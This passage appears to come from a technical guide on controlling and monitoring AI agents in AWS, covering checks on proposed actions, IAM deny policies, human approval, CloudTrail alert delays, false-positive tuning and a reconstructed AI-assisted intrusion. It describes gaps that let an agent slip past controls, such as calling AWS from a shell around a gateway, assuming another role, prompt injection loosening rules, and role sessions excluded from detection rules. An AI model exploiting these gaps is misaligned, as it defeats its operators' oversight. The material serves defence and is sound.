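Most of the rules so far raise an alert once a call is in the log. The same condition, for instance "an agent stops a trail", can also act earlier. A program between the agent and its tools can check each action the agent proposes, and AWS checks each request against its policies before carrying it out. The choice affects what information a rule can use and what its mistakes cost:

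| Where the rule acts | Information it can use | What it can stop | Cost of a false match | Cost of a miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proposed action | The tool and its arguments, often also the task and earlier steps | Actions that go through the checked tools | The task stalls or waits for a person | The request goes on to AWS's own check |
| Permission check | Principal, action, resource and condition properties of one request | The call, whatever route it took | AWS refuses legitimate work, perhaps halfway through a change | The call takes effect |
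| Log | The completed call, its result and other records | Only later calls, if someone reacts | A person's time | The call may go unnoticed |

### Checking the action an agent proposes

A rule for proposed actions works best when the tool takes a structured API request. The action and the name of the trail are then separate fields, and the rule can compare them much as it would in a log record. Many coding agents instead have a shell, a tool that runs any command written as text. The rule then has to search the text, say for `stop-logging`, which is what AWS's command-line tool calls the action:

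| What the agent runs | Text contains `stop-logging` | Logging stops |
|---|---|---|
| A direct command to stop the trail | Yes | Yes |
| A search for `stop-logging` in the company's documentation | Yes | No |
| A clean-up script that makes 40 calls, one of which stops the trail | No | Yes |
| An update from an infrastructure template that no longer includes the trail | No | Yes, through `DeleteTrail` |

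The rule could also search the script's contents, but the script's calls may depend on what it finds in the account as it runs. A template describes the resources that should exist, so the calls depend on how the account differs from the template. CloudFormation can list the planned changes beforehand in a "change set", and checking that list is safer than checking the command.

*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) describes a small language for writing rules about an agent's proposed actions. Each rule has a trigger, such as an agent being about to run Python code, a set of conditions, and a response. The response can be to stop, ask the user, have the model reconsider, or run a preset action. In one test, an agent received 750 risky instructions in 25 categories, with one hand-written rule per category. It proposed code in 422 cases, and the rules flagged 333 of them (79%). The paper's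 main figure is over 90%, which is consistent with these counts if one excludes two categories in which the agent's code turned out not to contain the relevant flaw.

The researchers inspected the 333 flagged programs and judged 58 (17%) harmless. Since every instruction in the test was risky, this doesn't show how often the rules would interrupt ordinary work. A separate test on household robot tasks gives some idea, as the share of safe tasks that the agent completed fell from 59% to 54%. Checking the conditions took only about three milliseconds in runs that averaged 25 seconds. The checks for code search its text, so they have the weaknesses in the table above. Wang and colleagues suggest that tracing how data moves through a program would make the checks more accurate.

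Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, use structured tool calls. A rule names a tool and sets conditions on its arguments. For `ops-agent`, a set of rules in this style might be:

```
forbid  stop_logging
allow   attach_role_policy  when role = "report-builder"
                            and policy is on the approved list
block everything else
```

Progent checks "forbid" rules before "allow" rules and blocks any call that matches neither. It then tells the agent why, so that the agent can try another way to finish its task. A language model writes the rules from the user's request and proposes changes as the agent learns more. This could be dangerous, because a support ticket or an email might contain hidden instructions meant to loosen the rules (an attack known as prompt injection). Progent therefore has a solver, a program that decides logical formulas, compare the old rules *P*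 with the proposed rules *P′*. If A(*P*) is the set of calls that *P* allows, the change takes effect automatically only when

A(*P′*) ⊆ A(*P*)

Any other change allows at least one new call and requires approval. In the example, limiting the agent to a shorter list of policies would not need approval, but adding a second role would.

Progent cut the share of successful attacks from 39.9% to 1.0% on AgentDojo, a benchmark with hidden instructions in banking, messaging, travel and office tasks, and from 70.3% to 3.9% on ASB, another benchmark. In both tests, every rule change was approved automatically to imitate a careless user, so the results mostly reflect how well the model wrote the rules. When a person reviewed the initial rules and every expansion of them, no attack on AgentDojo succeeded, and only 6% of the proposed rule changes needed approval.

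These are strong results, although AgentDojo doesn't cover cloud administration, where a single tool may offer thousands of operations. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) objects that Progent's guarantees depend on correct and complete policies, and that malicious tool results could lead to an update that loosens those policies. The solver prevents the second problem only if the approver rejects bad changes, and it can't stop a harmful call that the rules already allow.

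AWS sells such a system for its agent platform. According to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026), customers can write rules in plain language, and the software converts them into Cedar, AWS's open-source policy language. A gateway between the agent and its tools checks every request against these rules. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* explains that the gateway blocks everything by default and that a "forbid" rule overrides any "permit" rule. The gateway also hides from the model any tools that the rules would always deny.

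The software can also compare two versions of a policy. In AWS's example, a rule allows bulk discounts unless the order includes limited-edition products. Someone changes the exception to "limited-edition products *and* more than 200 items". The new version allows a discount on an order for 73 limited-edition items, which the old one blocked, even though the longer condition looks stricter. AWS gives no attack rates for the system that could be compared with Progent's.

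The gateway checks only what passes through it, so an agent that also has a shell and valid credentials can send the same request straight to AWS. AWS suggests removing general-purpose tools from agents that don't need them. A gateway tool that accepts a whole command as one argument would also bring back the problem of searching text.

### One deny in the permission check

AWS's permission check doesn't depend on how the agent wrote its command. A script that makes 40 calls causes 40 separate checks. The policy below forbids `ops-agent` to change trails:

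```json
{
  "Version": "2012-10-17",
  "Statement": [{
    "Effect": "Deny",
    "Action": [
      "cloudtrail:StopLogging",
      "cloudtrail:DeleteTrail",
      "cloudtrail:UpdateTrail",
      "cloudtrail:PutEventSelectors"
    ],
    "Resource": "*",
    "Condition": {
      "ArnLike": {
        "aws:PrincipalArn": "arn:aws:iam::*:role/ops-agent"
      }
    }
  }]
}
```

A company can attach this as a service control policy to all its accounts or a group of them. `aws:PrincipalArn` identifies the role without the session name, so the deny applies to every session of that role. Service control policies can restrict every identity in a member account, including the root user, but according to AWS they have no effect on users and roles in the management account.

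If `ops-agent` can assume `report-builder`, it can get around the policy, because its calls under that role don't match the condition. A company can avoid this by reversing the condition, using `ArnNotLike` with the name of an emergency role, so that the policy denies these calls to everyone else. Elastic likewise recommends restricting `StopLogging` to emergency roles. AWS Control Tower, a service for managing many accounts, bans changes to its organisation trail's configuration by default, and AWS's *Mandatory controls* lists this ban as compulsory in all groups of accounts.

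The list of denied actions also needs care. The sample policy in *CloudTrail Protection*, by the security company Tamnoon, denies deleting, updating and stopping a trail but omits `PutEventSelectors`, so an agent could still limit which events the trail records. The policy's tests cover only the three denied calls, so they would pass despite this gap.

The same Deny can go into a permissions boundary on the agent's role, and this also works for a company with a single account. The boundary also needs an Allow for everything else the role should be able to do. Someone with enough permissions in the account could remove the boundary, whereas a member account's administrators can't change or remove a service control policy.

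If a developer lets an agent use her role, a permissions boundary on that role restricts her as well. A Deny with the condition `aws:ViaAWSMCPService` would not block her direct calls, but it would also fail to block calls that an agent makes from a shell.

A mistake in an organisation-wide deny policy can stop legitimate work in every account at once. AWS strongly advises against attaching such a policy at the top of an organisation without thorough testing. The policy check also evaluates each request by itself, so it can't apply a rule such as "three refused calls in ten minutes".

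### A deny that stopped working

A deny can also stop working without anyone editing it. AWS used to have special permissions for its general MCP server, including `aws-mcp:InvokeMcp`, `aws-mcp:CallReadOnlyTool` and `aws-mcp:CallReadWriteTool`. Customers could deny these to keep agents from using the server. According to AWS, the three actions no longer have any effect, so denying them blocks nothing.

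An old Deny statement that has stopped working still looks like a safeguard to anyone who reads the policy. Calls that it should block succeed, and the people or agents making them have no reason to report it. A broken Allow, by contrast, usually causes an error that somebody complains about.

AWS's replacement denies all actions on all resources when `aws:ViaAWSMCPService` is true. This may be broader than what a customer had before, because the old actions, judging by their names, let customers block write tools while still allowing read tools. Customers who still want that distinction have to list the write actions in the new Deny.

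Such lapses are hard to find by reading policies, so it is better to test for them on a schedule. The test attempts a forbidden but harmless call, such as tagging an unused role through the MCP server, and raises an alert if AWS doesn't refuse it. The test identity needs permission to make the call directly. Otherwise, AWS would refuse the call because of the missing Allow, even if the Deny were broken.

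### Asking a person first

AWS suggests letting agents read freely, requiring approval for writes and blocking deletions. But its permission check can only allow or refuse a request. It can't hold the request while someone decides, so approval has to happen before the check.

The simplest way to require approval is for the agent's program to pause and ask for it. AgentSpec and Progent both support this, but the pause covers only calls made through tools that the program controls. A safer design leaves the permission out of the agent's normal role. After approval, a separate program opens a session under a second role, with a session policy that allows only the approved action on the approved resource. AWS then enforces the decision, even if the agent has shell access. These sessions last at least 15 minutes, so the agent could repeat the call during that time.

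The approver should see the actual request, including the role and policy it names, because the agent's summary may be wrong. The approval should cover only that request, so if the agent then replaces `ReadOnlyAccess` with `AdministratorAccess`, the program should ask again. For an infrastructure template, the approver should review the change set, and the program should apply only that change set. If nobody answers within a set time, refusing the request is the safer default.

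Approval takes people's time. If an agent makes 300 changes a day and each needs a 30-second review, someone spends two and a half hours a day reviewing and is unlikely to read the last hundred carefully. If only 18 of the changes need approval, the reviews take nine minutes.

### How late an alert comes

An alert from the log comes too late to stop the call that triggered it, and the delay determines how much more the agent can do before the alert arrives. According to AWS's *Getting and viewing your CloudTrail log files*, records arrive about five minutes after a call on average, but this isn't guaranteed. Elastic runs its StopLogging rule every five minutes. If a record takes five minutes to arrive and then waits up to five more for the next run, the alert comes five to ten minutes after the call. An agent that makes a call every two seconds would make another 150 to 300 calls in that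 time.

AWS may slightly overstate the delay. Cox (2023), in *How fast is CloudTrail today?*, measured it in the accounts of Tracebit, a security company. The delay averaged about two and a half minutes, and 99% of records arrived within slightly more than five minutes. Fewer than one in 3,000 took longer than ten minutes, but the slowest took over 16 hours. In a region with little activity, nearly every record took five minutes. Cox attributes this to CloudTrail starting a five-minute timer at the first call and delivering all the records together when it runs out. These are one company's figures from 2023, and other accounts may differ.

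The search window can make a rule miss a call entirely, which is worse than a delay. Elastic's rule searches the last six minutes. If it selected records by the time of the call, a record that took five minutes to arrive would stay in the window for only one more minute. With a run every five minutes, the rule would find that record only 20% of the time. The window should therefore use the time the record reached the log software, and Elastic has a setting for this.

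Event-driven delivery avoids the wait for the next run. CloudTrail also sends records to EventBridge, an AWS service that checks each record against the customer's rules as it arrives and can start a program in response. AWS describes this as near real time. AWS's *Amazon EventBridge announces up to 94% improvement in end-to-end latency* (2024) gives a 99th-percentile delay of 129 milliseconds for EventBridge alone. CloudTrail's delay in sending the record adds to this, so a team should measure the total delay by making a harmless change of its own.

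| Delivery | Record arrives after | Wait for the rule | Alert after the call |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Log search, AWS's average | 5 minutes | 0–5 minutes | 5–10 minutes |
| Log search, Cox's average | 2.5 minutes | 0–5 minutes | 2.5–7.5 minutes |
| EventBridge | CloudTrail's hand-over time | Usually under 0.13 seconds | Slightly more than the hand-over time |

EventBridge rules match only one record at a time, so detecting counts and sequences still requires searching stored records. By default, the rules don't match read-only management events, such as an agent looking up the status of a trail. They also require a trail with logging switched on, so they may receive nothing more after someone stops an account's only trail. AWS's *Managing data consistency in CloudTrail* explains that the old settings stay in force until the change has spread. An organisation trail that the agent can't stop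 should keep supplying records.

EventBridge could start a program that switches a stopped trail's logging back on within seconds. This works because restarting the trail does little harm even if the stop was legitimate. Automatically undoing a permission change is riskier because it might break a service that has already begun to use the new permissions.

### Choosing for each call

A team can combine the three places by going through the risky calls one at a time:

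1. **Count.** Look up how often the agent made the call in the past 90 days, and ask its owner whether the job requires it.
2. **Block** calls that the agent never needs, using an explicit Deny in AWS's permission check. Keep an alert for refused attempts.
3. **Require approval** for calls that it rarely needs.
4. **Alert** on the rest, through EventBridge if a fast reaction could limit the damage.
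5. **Be stricter with changes that nobody can undo.** An alert can't bring back a deleted database, so deletion may need approval even if it is fairly common.

A rough calculation shows why this order makes sense. Let *p* be the share of matching calls that are harmful and *L* the loss from a harmful call that goes through. Suppose that it costs $10 to read an alert, $20 to handle an approval (including the agent's waiting time) and $200 to refuse a harmless call, and that reviewers catch nine out of ten harmful calls. The average costs per call are then:

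```
alert only:  10 + p × L
approval:    20 + 0.1 × p × L
block:       200 × (1 − p)
```

With invented values for three calls by `ops-agent`, each option comes out cheapest once:

| Call | *p* | *L* | Alert only | Approval | Block |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Stop a trail, which its job never requires | 100% | $10,000 | $10,010 | $1,020 | **$0** |
| Attach a policy to a role | 5% | $10,000 | $510 | **$70** | $190 |
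| Delete a log group | 0.1% | $1,000 | **$11** | $20 | $200 |

A rough estimate of *p* is often enough. With these costs, approval has the lowest expected cost for policy attachments as long as between about 0.1% and 15% of them are harmful.

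## False alarms and how rules are narrowed

A rule's precision is the share of its matching calls that are harmful. It depends heavily on how rare harmful calls are in the account as a whole.

### How rarity limits precision

From here on, let *p* be the share of *all* calls that are harmful, whether or not they match the rule. Let *r* be the rule's recall and *f* its false positive rate, here meaning the share of harmless calls that raise an alert. Out of *N* calls, *pN* are harmful, and the rule catches *rpN* of them. The other (1 − *p*)*N* calls are harmless, but *f*(1 − *p*)*N* of them raise an alert too. Dividing the true alerts by all alerts makes *N* cancel out:

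```
precision = p × r / (p × r + (1 − p) × f)
```

Suppose an account receives 100,000 calls a day and ten of them are harmful, so that *p* is 0.01%. A broad rule and a narrower version of it might perform like this:

| | Broad rule | Narrow rule |
|---|---:|---:|
| Recall (*r*) | 90% | 30% |
| False positive rate (*f*) | 0.1% | 0.001% |
| True alerts per day | 9 | 3 |
| False alerts per day | 100 | 1 |
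| Precision | 8% | 75% |
| Harmful calls missed per day | 1 | 7 |

The broad rule ignores 99.9% of harmless calls, yet 11 out of 12 of its alerts are false. The narrow rule is much easier to work with but misses seven of the ten harmful calls. Ten harmful calls a day is also a high number. With only one a day, the broad rule's precision would be below 1% and the narrow rule's would be 23%.

Better recall would hardly improve the broad rule's precision. Catching all ten harmful calls would raise it from 8% to 9%, whereas cutting the false positive rate to a tenth of its current level would raise it to 47%. Roughly, more than half of the alerts are true only if *f* is smaller than *p* × *r*. For the broad rule, that means fewer than nine false alerts in 100,000 calls.

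Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000) applied this argument to computer security. The "base rate" is *p*, and the fallacy is to judge a test by its accuracy while ignoring how rare its target is. He imagined a small site that produces a million log records a day, including ten from each of two intrusions. Even a detector that flagged all 20 of those records would need a false positive rate of about 0.001% for two thirds of its alerts to be true. At 0.1%, only about 2% would be true, and Axelsson expected that nobody would care about the alarms at that point. He based that expectation on research on operators of power stations, paper mills and similar plants, because no one had run such experiments on intrusion detection. His traffic figures were assumptions, but the formula applies to any detector, whether people wrote it or a program learned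 it from data.

### Deployments that look like escalation

Axelsson predicted that the problem would get worse, because faster computers would produce more log records without a matching increase in intrusions. AI agents could have the same effect. If agents added 400,000 harmless calls a day to the example account, the broad rule would raise 500 false alerts instead of 100, and its precision would fall below 2%. Agents might also make more harmful calls than people do, but this would raise precision only if harmful calls increased faster than routine ones.

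The calculation assumes that agents' harmless calls match the rule no more often than other harmless calls. That is probably too optimistic for escalation rules. Suppose `ops-agent` has to publish a small program that writes a weekly report. It creates a role, attaches a policy to it and creates a Lambda function, passing it the role. All three steps are necessary, but each resembles a method of privilege escalation. An administrator who did this twice a day would leave six such records, while a group of agents that did it 200 times a day would leave 600, with the three steps of each deployment perhaps only seconds apart.

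This also weakens a common way of reducing false alarms, alerting only when two rules match the same caller. One ordinary deployment can trigger the rules for new roles, attached policies and passed roles together, so their matches are far from independent. If they were independent and each rule matched 0.1% of harmless activity, two rules would both match only 0.0001% of it. The method works better when the signals are largely unrelated. For example, one Elastic rule on detection.fyi requires a long-term access key to appear from a new network address and to have at least one other open alert of medium severity or higher.

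### Elastic's noise labels

Vendors could help customers by publishing the precision of their rules, but that would require knowing which alerts at which customers were true. Elastic instead gives many of its rules a noise label. Three of the labels in this table came up earlier, and detection.fyi lists the others:

| What the rule matches | Noise label | A likely harmless match |
|---|---|---|
| Someone stops a trail | Low | Planned maintenance |
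| A long-term key lists AI models, then runs one | Low | A developer tries out Bedrock |
| Someone makes sensitive IAM calls with temporary credentials | Medium | A deployment under a role |
| One session's credentials appear at several addresses | High | A laptop changes networks |
| A service assumes a role | High | A new service starts normal work |
| A user or the root account creates a Bedrock agent | Unknown | A developer starts a project |
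| Someone changes an existing Bedrock agent | Unknown | A developer updates its instructions |

The order is plausible. Elastic also marks the two "High" rules as "Aggressive", which suggests it doesn't expect every customer to enable them.

It is less clear what the labels are based on. Elastic's *About prebuilt rules* describes tags for things like a rule's data source, but Elastic doesn't appear to have published a threshold between "Low" and "Medium". Elastic (2025) says it uses data from triggered alerts to refine its rules, so the labels may reflect how many alerts customers receive. They could also be the rule author's judgement, as the severity ratings seem to be.

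Even a well-founded label would describe how often a rule raises alerts, not what share of those alerts are correct. For example, a rule that raised one alert a year, always about planned maintenance, would be quiet but have a precision of zero.

The "Medium" label may be too low for a company with many agents. Elastic wrote the IAM rule because, it says, people and programs rarely make sensitive permission changes with temporary credentials. But every role session uses temporary credentials, so any agent or deployment tool running under a role makes its permission changes with them. Because this is a first-seen rule, it shouldn't raise an alert each time, but new agents and roles would keep triggering it.

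### What the Bedrock agent rule leaves out

Elastic regards temporary credentials as suspicious in that rule, but uses them as a reason to ignore calls in another. Elastic's *AWS Bedrock Agent Created by IAM User or Root* (2026) looks for new AI agents on Bedrock, since an intruder could create one to send out data or keep access to the account. Its query has five tests:

```
the record comes from CloudTrail
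and the service is Bedrock
and the action is CreateAgent
and the call succeeded
and the caller is an IAM user or the root account
```

The last test excludes all role sessions. Elastic says these come from automated deployment pipelines and from engineers who use their company's sign-in system. It says deployment practices vary so much that including role sessions would cause false positives across its customers. The exclusion has been in Elastic's rule since the first version.

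An agent that works through a role is therefore outside the rule, whatever it creates:

| Who creates the Bedrock agent | Type of identity | Alert |
|---|---|---|
| A developer with a personal access key | User | Yes |
| A coding assistant with the developer's key | User | Yes |
| The deployment pipeline | Role session | No |
| `ops-agent`, although its task doesn't require it | Role session | No |
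| An intruder with the credentials of `ops-agent` | Role session | No |

Elastic's guide to the alert describes users and the root account as direct human credentials, but the second row shows that this is not always true. The guide also recommends that companies use roles to deploy agents in production. This is sensible advice, but the rule covers less activity as a company follows it, and would cover only the root account if everyone worked through roles.

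Elastic can't do much better with a rule for all its customers because it doesn't know their roles. A customer does, and could replace the last test with a more precise one:

```
and the caller's role is not on the list of deployment roles
```

A user or the root account would still raise an alert, since neither has a role on the list. `ops-agent` would also raise one, but the pipeline would not. The list may already exist, because Elastic recommends allowing only specific deployment roles to create Bedrock agents.

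Other rules have similar exclusions. One Elastic rule flags several identities checking their credentials from one address, but it excludes assumed roles and calls from major cloud networks. Another flags a caller that reads the start-up scripts of more than 20 servers within ten minutes, because these scripts often contain passwords. It excludes calls from those networks by Terraform, a tool that builds infrastructure from code. An agent that runs on a rented server and uses Terraform could fall under that exclusion.

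Another way to narrow a rule is to limit it to calls from a particular kind of program. Elastic's *AWS Sensitive IAM Operations Performed via CloudShell* (2026) covers nine calls, including those that create access keys and attach policies, but only if the user agent contains "CloudShell", the name of AWS's command line in the browser. This makes some sense for detecting an intruder who has taken over a console session, but it is a poor filter for agents, most of which presumably don't work in CloudShell.

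### What studies of alerts and analysts found

There is little published data on false alarms from cloud rules. Most studies of false alarms concern network traffic and come from security operations centres (SOCs), the teams that read alerts for their own company or for customers.

Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022), in *99% False Positives*, surveyed 20 SOC practitioners and interviewed 21 at seven SOCs. In the survey, 14 agreed that their tools often produced false positives and two disagreed. The 99% in the title comes from one analyst's remark about the alarms at their own SOC, not from a measurement. The researchers recruited participants through senior staff, so the sample wasn't random.

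The interviews are more useful for distinguishing two kinds of false positive. In a false alarm, nothing relevant to security happened. One SOC had a customer who sold "drop tables", a kind of folding table, and every sale set off a rule against database attacks because `drop table` is also a database command. In a benign trigger, the rule correctly finds what it was written to find, but there is a legitimate reason for it, as when a rule for outdated Java versions is triggered at a company that knowingly uses them. The interviewees attributed most of their false positives to benign triggers.

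Most false positives from a rule that flags policy attachments would also be benign triggers. The record correctly shows that someone attached a policy, so matching the text more carefully won't help. The rule needs information about which attachments the company expects.

*Ruling the Rules* (Vermeer, Van Eeten and Gañán, 2022) studied 130,000 network rules at a security company that monitors hundreds of customers' networks. The rules had raised 62 million alerts, and analysts considered 1.2% of these worth a closer look. About 650 rules (0.5%) caused more than 80% of the alerts, while the great majority never raised one. If cloud rules behave similarly, a team could remove most of its false alarms by improving a few rules.

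Teuwen, Zambon and colleagues (2025), in *Ruling the Unruly*, looked at what makes a rule noisy. Their data covered two customers of one SOC over 390 days, with about 30 million alerts and 42 incidents. That is one incident per 700,000 alerts, although the total includes alerts from rules that the SOC normally suppresses. They then compared 182 rules in six groups, each group aimed at a similar kind of attack:

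| Design choice | Effect on false positives | Where they found it |
|---|---|---|
| Match the harmful behaviour itself, not an indirect sign such as the user agent | 78% fewer | 81 rules for various exploits |
| Match only successful attacks | 36% fewer | Nine rules for one vulnerability, Log4j |
| Limit repeated alerts | 99% fewer | The same nine rules |
| Match a more general pattern | More | Three of the six groups |
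| Add exceptions | No significant effect | Two groups |

The result for exceptions is weak evidence either way, because only eight of the 182 rules had any. Teuwen and colleagues also point out that people may add exceptions mainly to rules that are already noisy, which would hide the benefit. The figure for repeated alerts needs some care too, because the researchers counted every alert beyond the number of incidents as unnecessary. Combining 100 alerts into one therefore reduces the count by 99, even if the rule matches the same traffic.

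An analyst at the SOC rewrote some of the noisiest rules based on these findings. Over 27 days, the new versions raised 98% fewer alerts than the old ones, a difference of about 167,000. On a public dataset of recorded attacks, they still detected every kind of successful attack that the old versions had. They no longer reported failed attempts, which the researchers counted as an improvement. Cloud rules can't always ignore failed attempts, because an agent's refused calls can deserve an alert.

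Both datasets depend on analysts to decide which alerts matter, and analysts make mistakes. In *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?* (Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese, 2026), 12 SOC employees reviewed real alarms from their own workplace. They correctly separated true alarms from false ones in 83% of cases but could rarely justify their decisions correctly.

Such errors can badly distort measured precision. If reviewers judged 83% of each kind of alert correctly, they would label about seven of the broad rule's 9 true alerts and 17 of its 100 false ones as harmful. The rule's precision would appear to be 22% instead of 8%, and the team would dismiss one or two harmful calls. The real error rates may differ between the two kinds of alert, and 12 people is a small sample, but a team should have a second person check at least some of the labels before relying on them.

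### Tuning a rule step by step

Elastic's *Tune detection rules* lists ways to reduce noise, including adding exceptions, disabling a rule, editing a copy of it, changing its risk score and suppressing repeated alerts. Elastic recommends exceptions because they remain in place when it updates the rule. It makes sense to start with the changes that reduce recall the least, though the guide doesn't set an order.

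Suppose a company uses the broadest version of the policy attachment rule, which matches every successful attachment. In 30 days, it raises 620 alerts (all numbers are invented):

| Calls | Alerts | Harmful |
|---|---:|---:|
| The pipeline gives new functions a policy for writing their own logs | 480 | 0 |
| `ops-agent` attaches policies from its approved list to `report-builder` | 96 | 0 |
| Administrators give colleagues access | 36 | 0 |
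| `ops-agent` attaches broader policies to its own role | 2 | 2 |
| Other | 6 | 0 |

Before it changes anything, the team should group the alerts by caller, policy and recipient, then read a few alerts from each large group and all of them in the small groups. A random sample is unreliable here. A sample of 50 alerts would miss both harmful calls about 85% of the time, and the team might conclude that the rule was useless.

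The team can narrow the rule by parameter, excluding the log-writing policy no matter who attaches it. This removes 480 alerts and loses very little coverage, because the policy grants few permissions. The exclusion is safe only while the policy's content stays the same, so if the company wrote the policy itself, the team also needs a rule that flags new versions of it.

**Narrow by identity.** Most of the remaining alerts concern `ops-agent`, and the quickest solution would be to exempt its role. A narrower exception combines the role with what it is supposed to do:

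```
exception:  the caller's role is ops-agent
            and the recipient is report-builder
            and the policy is on the approved list
```

The difference is easy to see in the results:

| Version of the rule | Alerts in 30 days | Harmful calls caught | Precision |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Every attachment | 620 | 2 | 0.3% |
| Without the log-writing policy | 140 | 2 | 1.4% |
| Also without the approved combination | 44 | 2 | 4.5% |
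| Also without any other call by `ops-agent` | 42 | 0 | 0% |

Exempting the whole role removes two more alerts, including the only two that mattered. The third version raises one or two alerts a day, which one person can easily read, so the team could stop narrowing the rule there even though its precision still looks poor.

Teuwen and colleagues warn that an attacker who knows about an exception can exploit it if it depends on something the attacker controls. The exception above should therefore test the role, not the session name or user agent.

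If the agent repeats the same call many times, the team can also combine the alerts, but it should group them by caller, recipient and policy. Grouping by caller alone could hide a harmful policy attachment in a burst of routine ones.

A broad rule can also remain in use without interrupting anyone. The SOC in *Ruling the Unruly* treated about 9,000 rules as "informational", meaning that analysts consulted their alerts only when investigating something else or searching for threats. A company could send only the 44 matches to a person and either treat the 620 as informational or have a learned model rank them.

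**Exceptions should expire.** Each exception should have an owner, a reason and an end date. Otherwise, an exception made for a migration may still be in place when the company later gives the migration role to an agent. The rule developers interviewed for *Ruling the Rules* said they updated rules when they had no other work planned or when a rule raised too many alerts, and neither would draw attention to an old exception. The team should also count the calls each exception suppresses. A count of zero suggests the exception is no longer needed. If the count rises suddenly, someone should read a few of the suppressed records.

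An end date is less suitable for the rules themselves. In Teuwen and colleagues' data, ten of the 42 incidents were detected only by rules that nobody had updated for more than two years.

The person who reads the alerts is often not the person who writes the rules. For *Alert Alchemy*, Vermeer, Kadenko and colleagues (2023) interviewed 17 professionals about how their organisations manage network rules. They recommended a defined way for analysts to report problems to rule developers. For cloud rules, the people who run the agents should be part of this process too, since they know when an agent's task is about to change.

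The team should retest the rules after every change. Each exception needs at least two test records. In the example, one would show `ops-agent` attaching an approved policy to `report-builder`, which should raise no alert. The other would be identical except that the policy is `AdministratorAccess`, which should raise one. The team should also rerun its staged harmful calls, because alert counts don't show whether the rules miss more harmful calls than before.

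## What fixed rules miss

A team can count false positives in its alert queue but not missed calls, because missed calls raise no alert. Documented incidents are a better guide to misses, since anyone can compare the recorded calls with a rule set and see which rules would have matched.

### The intrusion of 28 November 2025

Brucato and Clark, who work for the cloud security company Sysdig, reconstructed this intrusion from CloudTrail records. The attacker found an access key in a public storage bucket. The key belonged to an IAM user that the victim had probably created to run Bedrock tasks through Lambda functions. This user could read much of the account and change the code of functions. These are the main steps, timed from the theft of the key:

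| Time | Step | Record | Matching rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0:00 | Takes the key from a public bucket | A data event, missing by default | None |
| 0:06 | Tries to assume several roles, some of which fail | `AssumeRole` | A count of failed attempts, if there are enough |
| 0:08 | Replaces the code of the function `EC2-init` | A Lambda call, not an IAM call | Changed function code |
| About 0:08 | The new code creates a key for the administrator `frick` | `CreateAccessKey`, under the function's role | A key created for someone else |
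| 0:11 | `frick` creates the user `backdoor-admin` and makes it an administrator | `CreateUser`, `AttachUserPolicy` | `AdministratorAccess` attached to a user |
| By 0:58 | Checks whether Bedrock's model log is on | A read-only call | No tampering rule |
| 0:58–1:51 | Calls AI models 13 times | `InvokeModel` | A model that nobody in the account normally uses |
| 1:42 | Starts an expensive server for AI work | `RunInstances` | Neither rule family |

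The code change at 0:08 decided the outcome because the function, `EC2-init`, already had an administrator role, so whoever controlled its code controlled the account. A rule set limited to IAM calls and newly passed roles would not have matched this change. Sysdig has a rule for changed function code, but it would also match every routine release. TAC's graph calculation could have distinguished this change from most releases, or flagged the risk before the attack.

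A rule for the right call can still fail if it uses the wrong form of the call's name. The attacker also extended the function's time limit, and Brucato and Clark give that call as `UpdateFunctionConfiguration20150331v2`. A rule that matched only the exact name `UpdateFunctionConfiguration`, without the date and version at the end, would miss it.

Two rules from the escalation section give different results for the new key. The Sigma rule by faloker would match, since the caller's identity string presumably didn't contain `frick`. Splunk's search would not, because it leaves out callers working under a role. An investigator who did get an alert would see the function's role as the principal and would have to find out who had changed the code. A sequence rule could make this connection, because Lambda normally names the role session after the function:

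```
within 15 minutes:
    step 1: someone changes the code of a function
    step 2: a session named after that function
            creates a key or grants permissions
```

Few functions have a reason to create keys for people, so this rule should raise far fewer alerts than one for every code change.

A rule for `AdministratorAccess` would have caught the attachment at 0:11, which is the easiest call to match. The narrowest version of that rule in the escalation section would have missed it, because `frick` attached the policy to `backdoor-admin` and not to itself.

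With a delay of five to ten minutes, an alert on that attachment would have come between 0:16 and 0:21. The attacker was already an administrator by then but didn't call a model until 0:58, and kept access until 1:51. Someone responding within half an hour could have prevented much of what followed. Brucato and Clark list the Sysdig rules that fit the attack but don't report that any raised an alert at the time.

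None of the calls Brucato and Clark describe would have matched a rule for audit tampering, because the model log was already off and the attacker had no reason to change it. Elastic's rule for that log matches a record of a change to the setting, and no such record exists if nobody ever switched the log on. A scheduled program that reads the setting and alerts if the log is off would have found the problem before the attack. A rule could also match the attacker's check of the setting, which Brucato and Clark say they have seen in earlier thefts of AI access, but an ordinary compliance tool might make the same call.

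### Which signs point to AI

Brucato and Clark call the intrusion AI-assisted. They cite its speed and the traces the attacker left: a script that tries to download training code from a repository that doesn't exist, attempts to reach account numbers outside the victim's organisation, a session named `claude-session`, and tidy code with comments and thorough error handling.

The missing repository is probably the strongest sign, because language models often invent plausible addresses. The account numbers are a weaker sign. One of them, 123456789012, is a standard placeholder in AWS's documentation, so a person could have copied it from an example. The session name and the speed are also weaker signs, because the caller chooses the name and a prepared script can be fast too.

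These signs make it likely that a model wrote some of the code. Brucato and Clark could only infer that a model also made decisions during the attack, because they had no record of the attacker's exchanges with one. Some press reports dropped this distinction. For example, HotHardware's *AWS Cloud Breach Achieved Admin Access In Record Time* states as fact that the attacker deployed language models within seconds of getting the keys. Most of the rules above apply in the same way whether or not a model was involved, because they test the call and its parameters.

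### Missing and incomplete records

The simplest kind of gap is a data event that a default trail leaves out. Stealing the key and running the function were both such events. The trail would have shown the changed code and the new key, but not the function run that connected them.

Other gaps come from incomplete log records, such as those missing request parameters. A rule that needs the missing information returns "no", the same result as for a harmless call. Adding rules doesn't help, because they all read the same log.

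A team can look for these gaps without knowing any attack. It lists the actions it would want to hear about, performs a harmless version of each in a test account, and notes which ones leave a record with the fields its rules need:

| Result of the test | What the team can do |
|---|---|
| No record | Turn on data events, if they cover the action, or use another log |
| A record without the needed field | Look the value up elsewhere, for instance in a list of roles |
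| A complete record, but no alert | Write or repair a rule |
| An alert | Repeat the test on a schedule |

For actions in the first row that no log covers, an explicit Deny is the better control, provided the agent doesn't need them.

### Services that are newer than the rules

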